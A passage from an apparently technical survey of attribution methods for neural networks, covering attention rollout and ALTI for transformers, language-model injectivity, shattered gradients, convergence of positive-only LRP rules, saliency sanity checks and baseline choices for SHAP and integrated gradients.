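Raw attention is informative in the first layer, where positions still correspond to tokens, but nearly useless in the middle layers, where rollout and flow do much better. But these results come from a small model on a task where one noun usually determines the answer. The paper compared all three methods with input gradients on another model, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), which classified film reviews by sentiment. All three correlated only weakly with the gradients in the last layer, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

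Left-to-right models need a further correction, because more positions can attend to early tokens than to later ones. In the two-token example, suppose the first position can attend only to itself. The second position then keeps 0.75 of its own token's share in each layer and never regains what it loses. After three layers, that share is 0.75³ ≈ 0.42, and the first token has the other 0.58. With enough layers, rollout would give the first token almost all the credit at every position, whatever the words were. Abnar and Zuidema therefore recommend normalising for how many tokens each position can attend to before applying either method to such a model.

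### Measuring more of the layer

Rollout uses only the attention weights and a fixed half share for the residual connection. It leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply, even though a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing. It also omits the normalisation steps and the feed-forward blocks.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced a method called ALTI to address most of these omissions. If we hold the attention weights and the normalisation scale fixed, the output y of an attention block at one position is a sum of vectors, one for each token position, plus a constant. The vector for the position itself includes the residual connection, so its share comes from the model's actual values. ALTI scores each vector t by how close it lies to the output:

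score ∝ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − t‖₁)

The subscript 1 means the method adds up absolute values, which keeps a few unusually large coordinates from dominating the result. ALTI scales the scores to sum to 1 and multiplies the layers' score matrices together, as rollout does.

Ferrando and colleagues compared methods by deleting the tokens that each ranked highest and measuring the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on short film reviews, the drop was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with one form of integrated gradients and 0.074 with rollout. ALTI also gave the best result on the other datasets and models in their main comparison. Its scores were more consistent across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. But the deletion test can produce unnatural sentences. ALTI also ignores the classifier that follows the last layer, so it gives the same explanation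 for "positive" as for "negative". Gradients and relevance propagation, by contrast, start from a chosen output and work backward.

ALTI omits the feed-forward blocks, which contain many of a transformer's parameters. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes them with a method called Value Zeroing. In one layer, the method sets token j's value vector to zero in every attention head without changing the attention weights. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block, and measures how far the state at position i has moved. Removing the token would also change the attention weights, so the measurement would mix two effects.

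The paper tested the method on sentences in which one cue word determines the correct form of a masked word, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne". Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight than the other mixing methods did. The researchers also combined the layers and compared the scores with blank-out scores on a BERT model tuned for the task. The rank correlation was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI and −0.07 for attention weights combined by rollout, which achieved 0.71 on the small six-layer model. Even the highest of the three BERT correlations is modest. BERT was also never trained with one token's vector set to zero in a layer, so part of the measured movement may come from the unfamiliar intervention.

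These papers also disagree about how much BERT mixes tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the size of the residual term with the contributions from other tokens, and concluded that BERT mostly preserves each token's representation within a layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual stream already contains context from earlier layers, so a large residual term doesn't mean that the original token has been preserved. The two claims are compatible, because one layer can make a small change to its input while the changes from twelve layers add up to a large one.

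The same paper criticises gradients as a way to study individual layers. Its gradient scores highlighted the cue words most in the early layers, but in a separate test the masked word's state became more informative about singular and plural in the later layers. The gradient scores were computed from the model's final answer, while Brunner and colleagues computed theirs from hidden states, so the result is a reason for caution about Brunner and colleagues' percentages but does not directly refute them.

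### Newer measurements on decoders

BERT-Base is an older model, and most current language models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Newer studies of decoders often measure something other than shares of the input, so their results can't extend the BERT series of 30.6%, 14.4% and 10.7%.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, tested ten models, from BERT-Base to the decoders Qwen3.6-27B and OLMo 3-32B. They placed each of 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and compared the word's 128 states at a given layer. The more those states differ, the more the context has altered the word. To measure how much information a word carries by itself, they asked the model 150 questions about it, such as whether the word is male or female, and calculated how far the answers differed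 from the average over all words.

In Llama 3.2-1B, the model the researchers report on in most detail, words that carry little information changed more with context than more informative words did. A pronoun like "he" means little until the model connects it to someone, while "Newton" is already specific. A single median for all tokens, like the one for BERT, doesn't show this variation. Many of the word and template combinations were ungrammatical, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only the grammatical ones.

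*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) compares the token embedding with the contextual part added to it in the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium, an older decoder with 24 layers. The embedding keeps a length of about 3.1 throughout, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 near the start to 9.7 near the end. The two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, which the paper interprets as context overwriting the token's identity. Some of the contextual part may come from feed-forward blocks processing the token itself, so the figures probably overstate the influence of other tokens.

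Other researchers still use the attention weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines a mixing score that is 0 when a position puts all its attention on one token and 1 when it spreads attention evenly. The paper reports that mixing often peaks in the early layers, and that models like Llama can also mix heavily in the middle layers. The score measures how widely each layer attends, not how mixed its input already is. In the two-token example, it would be 1 in every layer, even as a token's share at its own position fell from 0.75 to 0.5625. The identifiability problem also applies to the score because it is computed from raw weights.

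### Mixed but recoverable

Mixing doesn't necessarily destroy information. After three layers of the rollout example, with a and b for the two tokens, the positions hold

m₁ = 0.5625a + 0.4375b
m₂ = 0.4375a + 0.5625b

Adding the two mixtures gives a + b, and subtracting them gives (a − b)/8, so anyone with both mixtures can work out both tokens exactly. However, recovering a − b multiplies any error in the difference by eight, and this factor doubles with every layer.

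Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to convert each state in BERT back into an input embedding, then picked the closest embedding in the same text. This identified 93% of tokens correctly from the last layer. At 30% of positions in that layer, another token had the largest share, so at least 23% of all positions must have been identifiable even though a different token influenced them more. The lookup only had to choose among the few dozen tokens of one text, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

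Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, made a much stronger claim about decoders. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. They proved that, under certain conditions, two different prompts never lead to the same state at the last token, with probability one. The conditions are:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
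- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner.
- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights has probability zero of landing in. The paper rules out the first case by giving one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final states. It then shows that gradient descent can't move a continuous distribution of weights into the measure-zero set.

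Injectivity guarantees that different inputs produce different states, but those states may be too close together to tell apart in practice. For example, the sum x₁ + √2·x₂ is different for every pair of whole numbers, so it identifies both inputs even though it mixes them completely. But (7, 0) gives 7 and (0, 5) gives about 7.07, so rounding the sums to whole numbers makes the two pairs indistinguishable.

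Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, meaning no two states closer than 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The theoretical guarantee is less secure, because *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) excludes clipping and low-precision updates from its analysis of training, and these can break the argument. Its tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models found no collisions at full precision or with internal values rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. The hardest pairs of prompts to separate also became harder to separate as prompts grew longer.

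The title's word "invertible" also needs qualification, because the paper's recovery algorithm requires the states at every position of a layer, not just the last one. The algorithm recovers the prompt from left to right, using the tokens already found and trying candidates for the next until one reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not give an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state, leaving this to future work.

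In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a language model and trained a second network to reconstruct the whole text from the state at the last token.

| Tokens recovered from the last state | 16-token texts | 512-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 5.6% |

As a control, Badger ran the same test on smaller networks with 512-token texts. The test recovered 33.5% of tokens from a transformer trained to reproduce its input and 77% from another kind of network trained the same way, so the method can find information when it is accessible. It recovered 5.0% from a transformer trained to predict the next token, barely more than the 4.7% from an untrained one.

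These results are consistent with the injectivity theorem, which also covers untrained models. The theorem establishes that the final states of two different prompts differ somewhere in their digits, whereas Badger measured what a second network could learn to extract with limited computing, about 24 hours on one H100 chip. A more powerful decoder might recover more.

### Present but unused

Attribution requires knowing what information a model uses, and being able to recover information from a layer doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a layer holds the pair (x₁, x₂) and the output is x₁. Then x₂ is perfectly recoverable from the layer, but its correct attribution is zero because the output doesn't depend on it.

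Badger argues that predicting the next token normally requires only a handful of the earlier ones, so training for prediction gives a model little incentive to keep the others in an accessible form. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from injectivity that the last state faithfully encodes the full input, and that this provides a sound foundation for studying what models compute. Injectivity does imply that failing to read a token from the state doesn't prove the token is missing. But the theorem applies equally to a word that decides the prediction and to a stray comma, so it can't be used to rank tokens by importance.

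To show that a model uses information, an experimenter has to change that information and observe the effect on the output. Cho and colleagues did this for context carried from one word to another. They ran short sequences such as "Newton, he", saved the state of "he", and inserted it in place of the ordinary state of "he" while the model answered other questions. The change in the answers measured how much the context from "Newton" in the state of "he" affected later computation. Male names had a stronger effect through "he" than through "she", and nouns for people and animals had a stronger effect through "who" than through "which".

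## Gradients and relevance scores sent back through many layers

Testing inputs by changing them requires running the network once for every change. Backward methods take much less computation because they score every input in a single pass from the last layer to the first. The simplest backward method computes the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. For an image classifier, the scores form a saliency map, a picture the same size as the input image.

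In deep networks, gradient saliency maps often look like random noise. Other rules for sending scores backward through the layers produce much cleaner maps, but many of them give nearly the same map for the class "cat" as for "dog".

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues studied how the slope of a network's output changes from one input to the next. They built untrained networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and plotted the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope drifts like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar slopes. With 24 layers, the gradients become what they call "shattered". The plot looks like white noise, and the slope at one input doesn't help predict the slope at the next.

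In their theory, the slope is the sum of the weights of all active paths. If the weights are random with an average of zero, different paths have uncorrelated weights, so two inputs have correlated slopes only because they share active paths. Each layer of a plain network halves the fraction of active paths that two typical inputs share, so the correlation between their slopes is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers.

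With a residual connection, a path can either pass through a layer or skip it. Two inputs always share the skipping route, and they share the route through the layer half the time. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the slope by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance between two slopes by 1 + ½ = 3/2, so the correlation falls as (3/4)^L over L layers. This decay is slower than in a plain network but still exponential.

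Most residual networks for images use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard size across a batch of examples. The running total grows as layers add to it, and batch normalisation divides by its size, so each new layer contributes less than the one before. Some designs also multiply every layer's update by a small constant β. With both, the correlation falls only as about 1/(β√L) in very deep networks. That expression is too rough for ordinary depths (it gives 1 for 100 layers and β = 0.1), so the table uses the exact products behind the theorems.

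| Correlation between slopes at two inputs | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no normalisation | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

All of these theorems describe networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, and they call the effect of shattering on training an important open problem. Without batch normalisation, deep layers in a plain network increasingly respond to every input in the same way, so the slopes should be more alike than 1/2^L implies.

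The researchers wanted to know why very deep networks are hard to train. They designed starting weights that make a ReLU network behave like a linear one at first, which removes the shattering. With these weights, they could train networks of about 200 layers without residual connections. This is good evidence that shattering hampers learning, but it isn't evidence about the saliency maps of trained networks.

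Shattered gradients are still the correct slopes at their inputs, but they can produce unrelated attribution maps for two images that look the same to a person.

### Smoothing explains a smoother function

An obvious remedy for noise is averaging. A method called SmoothGrad adds random noise u to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. The average of the slopes equals the slope of the average:

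E[∇f(x + u)] = ∇E[f(x + u)]

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a different function, the network's average output around x. Take f(x) = ReLU(x) at x = −0.5, with noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The neuron is off, so its slope is 0. But a quarter of the noisy copies land above zero, where the slope is 1, so the averaged slope is 0.25, which is correct for the smoothed function but not for the network. It may still be more useful to someone who wants to know how the network behaves in the wider neighbourhood, as long as they know it is an average over that neighbourhood.

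Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, analysed many methods as gradients of smoother stand-ins for the model. They measured how grainy a map is by its expected frequency, the average rate at which its values vary across the image. They defined the explanation gap as the squared difference between the model's gradient and the stand-in's, summed over the data. Because most methods never construct their stand-in explicitly, the researchers could not compute this gap directly and used the change in graininess as a proxy.

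The table gives their results for a small convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a set of photographs, and for the same network with ReLU replaced by softplus, a smooth version of it. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. GradCAM uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map.

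| | ReLU: graininess | ReLU: gap | Softplus: graininess | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |

For the ReLU network, every method that made the map noticeably cleaner also introduced a gap of about 0.1. For the softplus network, the plain gradient is about half as grainy and has no gap, because the model itself is smoother. Changing the model instead of the explanation can therefore produce a cleaner map, but smoother activation functions gave lower accuracy when training ran until progress stopped.

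The proxy can miss real differences because it ignores where things are in the image. A map shifted sideways by ten pixels would have the same graininess and a gap of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count ignoring position as an advantage, but it means a small gap can't establish faithfulness. For instance, the zero gap for guided backpropagation in the softplus network only shows that its map is as grainy as the gradient's.

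Their results for trained networks also don't fully fit the shattering explanation. Changing the depth hardly affected the graininess, residual connections affected it only slightly, and batch normalisation increased it a lot. The researchers leave open how to reconcile this with the earlier finding that residual connections reduce gradient noise. However, Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs in untrained networks, whereas expected frequency compares neighbouring pixels within one map, mostly for networks of three to five layers. It is therefore still unclear how much of the graininess in a trained network's map comes from shattering.

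### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another approach is to replace the gradient with a quantity that behaves better on its way back. In 2015 Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the output value as "relevance" and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If neuron i has the value aᵢ and feeds neuron j through the weight wⱼᵢ, the basic rule is

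Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( wⱼᵢaᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖaₖ ) · Rⱼ

This gives the exact scores for a single linear layer, and researchers hoped that a chain of exact steps would explain the whole network. But in a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so its scores have the same noise. The individual shares can also be huge. If a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, they sum to 0.1, so the shares are 50 and −49.

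Many practitioners therefore use the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [wⱼᵢaᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ [wⱼₖaₖ]⁺ ) · Rⱼ

Here [·]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Every share is now between 0 and 1, and the shares of each neuron's relevance sum to 1, so the scores still add up to the output. The maps are clean and usually outline recognisable objects. Two other methods, Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop, use the same rule.

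### A two-by-two example

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, a cat score and a dog score, and is built from pairs of layers. Each pair takes the values a₁ and a₂ and computes

h₁ = ⅔a₁ + ⅓a₂ and h₂ = ⅓a₁ + ⅔a₂

g₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ and g₂ = 2h₂ − h₁

The h layer mixes the two values and the g layer separates them again, since g₁ equals a₁ and g₂ equals a₂. Every ReLU is active when the inputs are positive, so the cat score is x₁ and the dog score is x₂, however many pairs the network has. At the input (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the exact attribution is (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog.

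Under the z⁺ rule, g₁ has only one positive contribution, from h₁, so all of its relevance goes there. The relevance of h₁ then splits into ⅔ for a₁ and ⅓ for a₂. One pair of layers thus multiplies the relevance by

Z = [ ⅔ ⅓ ]
    [ ⅓ ⅔ ]

and n pairs multiply it by Zⁿ.

| Pairs of layers | Cat map | Dog map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
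| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) |
| 10 | (0.50001, 0.49999) | (0.49999, 0.50001) |

Each pair shrinks the difference between the maps by a factor of three, so after ten pairs the maps are nearly identical, even though the two scores depend on entirely different inputs. In the network, x₂ adds ⅔ to g₁ through h₁ and subtracts ⅔ through h₂. These contributions cancel, but the z⁺ rule counts only the positive one.

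### Why positive-only rules converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this happens in general. Under the z⁺ rule each layer is a matrix with no negative entries, and the saliency map is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the output. If the columns of the product are drawn as arrows, they all point into the positive quadrant. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the arrows with non-negative mixtures of them, which must lie between the old ones. The arrows therefore get closer together with every layer until they all point the same way.

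A matrix whose columns all point the same way has rank 1, which means it can be written as C = cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Applying it to any relevance vector v gives

Cv = (γᵀv) · c

The relevance from the later layers affects the saliency map only through the single number γᵀv, which scales the whole map or flips its sign. People normalise saliency maps before looking at them. This removes the scale and leaves c, which is the same for every class.

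The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The example meets these conditions if each pair of layers is treated as a single matrix. If two columns are orthogonal, the corresponding neurons share no common source, so nothing makes their maps more alike. Fully connected layers satisfy the conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. In ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, the last convolutional layers use a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, which a few overlapping patches cover completely.

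The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues tested how close real networks come to its limit. They used 200 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older network without residual connections. They replaced the relevance at the final layer with random vectors, sent these back to the input and compared the directions of the results. For nearly all the modified backward rules, the median cosine similarity was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT.

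They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The two maps scored very close to 1 under the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 under the others. This comparison used only real outputs of the unmodified network, whereas the random vectors may have been unlike anything that occurs in practice.

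A rule can let some negative relevance through and still converge. The αβ rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts the negative shares multiplied by β, where α − β = 1. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because its matrices can have negative entries, but the common setting α = 2, β = 1 still converged. Much larger values of α and β avoided convergence but gave noisy maps. With this family of rules, users seem to have to choose between the noise of the gradient and a clean map that doesn't reflect the later layers.

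Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. Its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so the rank-1 argument doesn't apply. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis indicating that the method tends to reconstruct the input image.

### How DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT replaces gradients with differences between the network's values on the actual input and on a reference input, or baseline. It keeps separate totals of positive and negative relevance, but negative relevance that goes back through a negative weight joins the positive total.

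In the two-input example with a zero reference, the cat output sends 2 units of relevance to h₁ and −1 to h₂. Input x₁ then receives 2 × ⅔ − 1 × ⅓ = 1, and x₂ receives 2 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = 0. These scores are exact, and they remain so for any number of pairs.

To test whether the mixing was preventing convergence, Sixt and colleagues kept DeepLIFT's positive and negative totals separate and changed nothing else about the method. DeepLIFT then converged too, as the theory predicts, which is strong evidence that the mixing was the cause. DeepLIFT may still be wrong in other respects, because its scores depend on the reference input and on a convention for dividing up any interaction.

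Other fixes worked only partly. One composite method uses the basic LRP rule for the fully connected layers at the end and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the last layers affect its maps only by making whole areas of the image stronger or weaker, without changing the detail within them. On ResNet-50, which has just one fully connected layer, the convergence remained. Contrastive versions subtract the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. The result depends more on the class, but the underlying matrices still converge.

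Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the failure because there is no known correct map to compare with. The standard test images also contain a single object, so a map that highlights it looks right for any class. In some uses the failure may also do little harm. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, simple local features are predictive and there is no competing object to confuse them with.

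### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the best-known test for this kind of failure two years earlier. A network's weights store what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of the network. The researchers randomised the weights of trained networks one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a companion test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

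The gradient and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but in their own runs the guided backpropagation map still didn't change when they randomised the last layer.

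Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. Many displays ignore the signs, and without them the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several more blocks of layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so their maps partly reproduce the image itself. On images of digits, for example, every black pixel has a value of zero and so gets a score of zero from any network.

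Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised several objections to using the test to rank methods. Several of these researchers helped create LRP, which tends to fail the test, but their arguments don't depend on that.

A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random numbers each time would get an excellent score on the test. SSIM contains the covariance between two maps, and Binder and colleagues proved that, for maps with given averages and no negative covariance, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. The gradient resembles noise in deep ReLU networks, so some of the gradient's success on the test may come from shattering rather than sensitivity to the model.

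Randomising the top layers also leaves part of the model in place. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it whatever g is, so a faithful map should score that pixel near zero before and after randomisation. Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the new outputs were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

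They also found that a different test reversed the ranking. When they replaced image regions with blurred copies and compared the effects with the scores, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because their maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. But the paper compared separately trained models, which can differ in every layer. A rule that ignores the last layer could still pass, because the early layers of the two models may already respond to different objects.

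These objections make the randomisation test less reliable for ranking methods, and failing it doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. They affect the rank-1 result much less, because that result is a proof about the rules themselves and its main measurements use the network's unchanged weights. In the two-input example, the z⁺ maps for cat and dog become identical without any randomisation.

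### Relevance rules for transformers

Transformers create further difficulties for LRP. They normalise each token's values by their own mean and variance and compute attention weights from the input, so a rule designed for weighted sums no longer conserves relevance from layer to layer. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes two ways of dealing with this. Some rules treat the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants and send relevance only through the information that the attention heads carry. The resulting scores show what the model did with the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them, so a token that mattered only by directing attention to another token gets no credit. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also sends relevance back through the calculation of the attention weights, so such a token can receive credit.

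The 2026 paper compared these rules on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 565 test images and settings chosen for good localisation. Localisation measures how well the relevance falls inside the object's outline. Pixel flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels and tracks how quickly the output falls, so a lower score is better. The Routing Game is the paper's adaptation of the αβ rule.

| | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) |
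|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Routing Game | 0.711 | 7.48 |

AttnLRP was the most faithful by the pixel-flipping measure, well ahead of the gradient. The Routing Game matched the object outlines best but was less faithful than SmoothGrad. A map that better matches where a person sees the object can therefore be less accurate about what the network used.

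It is less certain whether such rules also avoid the loss of detail. LRP-γ multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before computing the shares, and AttnLRP used the same kind of boost in this comparison, with γ = 0.05 for linear layers. These rules keep negative relevance, so the rank-1 theorem doesn't apply. But in the two-input example, a boost only slows the convergence. The correct cat map is always (1, 0), but after ten pairs of layers the computed map is (0.77, 0.23) for γ = 0.05, (0.54, 0.46) for γ = 0.25 and almost exactly even for γ = 2. Results may be better in real transformers because their residual connections let relevance bypass each layer.

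The randomisation results in the 2026 paper suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. After the researchers randomised all of ViT-B/16, the map from the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, ignoring the sign, which was the highest of all the methods. They then compared the backward calculations, treating each as a distribution over the routes that relevance takes through the network. By this measure, the calculation changed greatly as soon as they randomised the first layer, and it soon differed from the original about as much as it would in a completely random network. The routes are therefore sensitive to the weights, but much of that sensitivity disappears when the relevance from all of them is added up at each pixel. The researchers accept that the maps still fail the test, and a person using the method normally sees only the map.

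## Removing inputs, sharing credit and the impossibility theorems

Backward methods need a rule for every kind of layer, and the rule can distort the scores. Other methods avoid this by changing the input, running the network again and comparing the outputs, without using its internal layers. Their scores depend only on the function the network computes, which altered inputs the method tries, and how it divides the results among the features.

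### Three ways to query a model

Occlusion applies the single removal rule by covering one part of the input at a time and recording how much the output changes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 runs if each run covers one pixel, but 196 if each covers a 16-by-16 patch. Occlusion misses inputs that can replace each other. For the function max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1), with a zero baseline, covering either input leaves the output at 1, so both inputs score zero even though together they account for the whole output.

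SHAP applies the Shapley value to models. For max(x₁, x₂) it gives each input ½, because whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1. The software usually samples subsets of the inputs instead of trying them all.

Integrated gradients measures the slope of the model's output at points on the line from the baseline to the input. In practice, backpropagation computes each slope, but the slope is a property of the function, so someone with no access to the layers could estimate it from the outputs at two nearby inputs. Completeness means the scores should add up to the change in the output, so if they don't, the method needs more points.

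Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write that occlusion methods are generally more faithful than gradient methods but slower. To speed up attribution, they train a second network to predict it in one pass. Training rewards attributions whose top-ranked pixels preserve the original model's output when the rest of the image is covered, so they query that model on covered images during training instead of for each explanation.

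### What to put in place of a missing input

An ordinary network has no way to represent an absent input, so all of these methods must replace a removed input with something else. Sometimes the result is easy to interpret. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", replacing "never" with a mask turns a classifier's score from positive to negative, and a person would also read the remaining words as negative. But when half the words of a long review are masked, the network still returns a score even though there may be no right answer.

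The network's response to such an input may have little to do with anything it learned. Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two models fit the data equally well:

- Model A: f = x₁
- Model B: f = x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − ½)

The extra term in model B is zero for every training example. At the input (1, 1), setting x₂ to zero leaves model A's output at 1 but raises model B's to 6. Model B would fit the data just as well with a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, so the measured effect of removing x₂ is pure extrapolation.

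Sarpong and Commey call the two definitions of absence given earlier for the Shapley value single-reference (fixed baseline values) and conditional (values that fit the features still present). They also describe a marginal version, which takes absent features from other examples in the data, ignoring the features that are still present. Here are the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) under each definition:

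| Absent features become | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (single reference) | (1, 0) | (3.5, −2.5) |
| Values from other examples (marginal) | (0.5, 0) | (1.125, −0.625) |
| Values that fit the remaining features (conditional) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The first two definitions test the models on combinations such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. The conditional definition avoids these combinations and gives both models the same scores. However, as in the earlier linear example, it credits a feature that model A doesn't use. It also requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. Most SHAP software uses the marginal version for convenience.

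Integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for both models because the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays within the data. In other cases, the line can leave the data. The points between a black image and a photograph are darker copies of the photograph, which a network may handle well, but a point halfway between a zero embedding and a word's embedding usually corresponds to no word.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows experimentally that the choice of baseline matters for trained networks too. The researchers used integrated gradients to predict how networks respond to changes in single features. Setting every feature in the baseline to its average generally gave worse predictions than setting every feature to its minimum, even though the averages look like a more ordinary input. The experiment doesn't establish that extrapolation caused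 the difference. Testing that would require a comparison with a network trained to handle absent inputs.

The choice of replacement also affects tests of attributions. An insertion curve tracks the output's recovery as features are added in order of rank, while a deletion curve tracks the output as they are removed. As Møller and colleagues define the two curves, each would determine the other if both used the same replacement for missing pixels. By convention, though, deletion uses zeros and insertion uses a blurred copy of the image, so any disagreement between the tests comes from the different replacements.

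### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

An attribution rule may give an applicant's income a positive score in a loan model even when a slightly higher income would not raise the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any attribution rule that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

Their linearity condition concerns functions that are sums of one function per feature, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). A linear rule gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Completeness then fixes the score of feature i as fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the baseline, so all complete and linear rules give the same scores for these functions.

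The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include functions that behave in either of the ways in question inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

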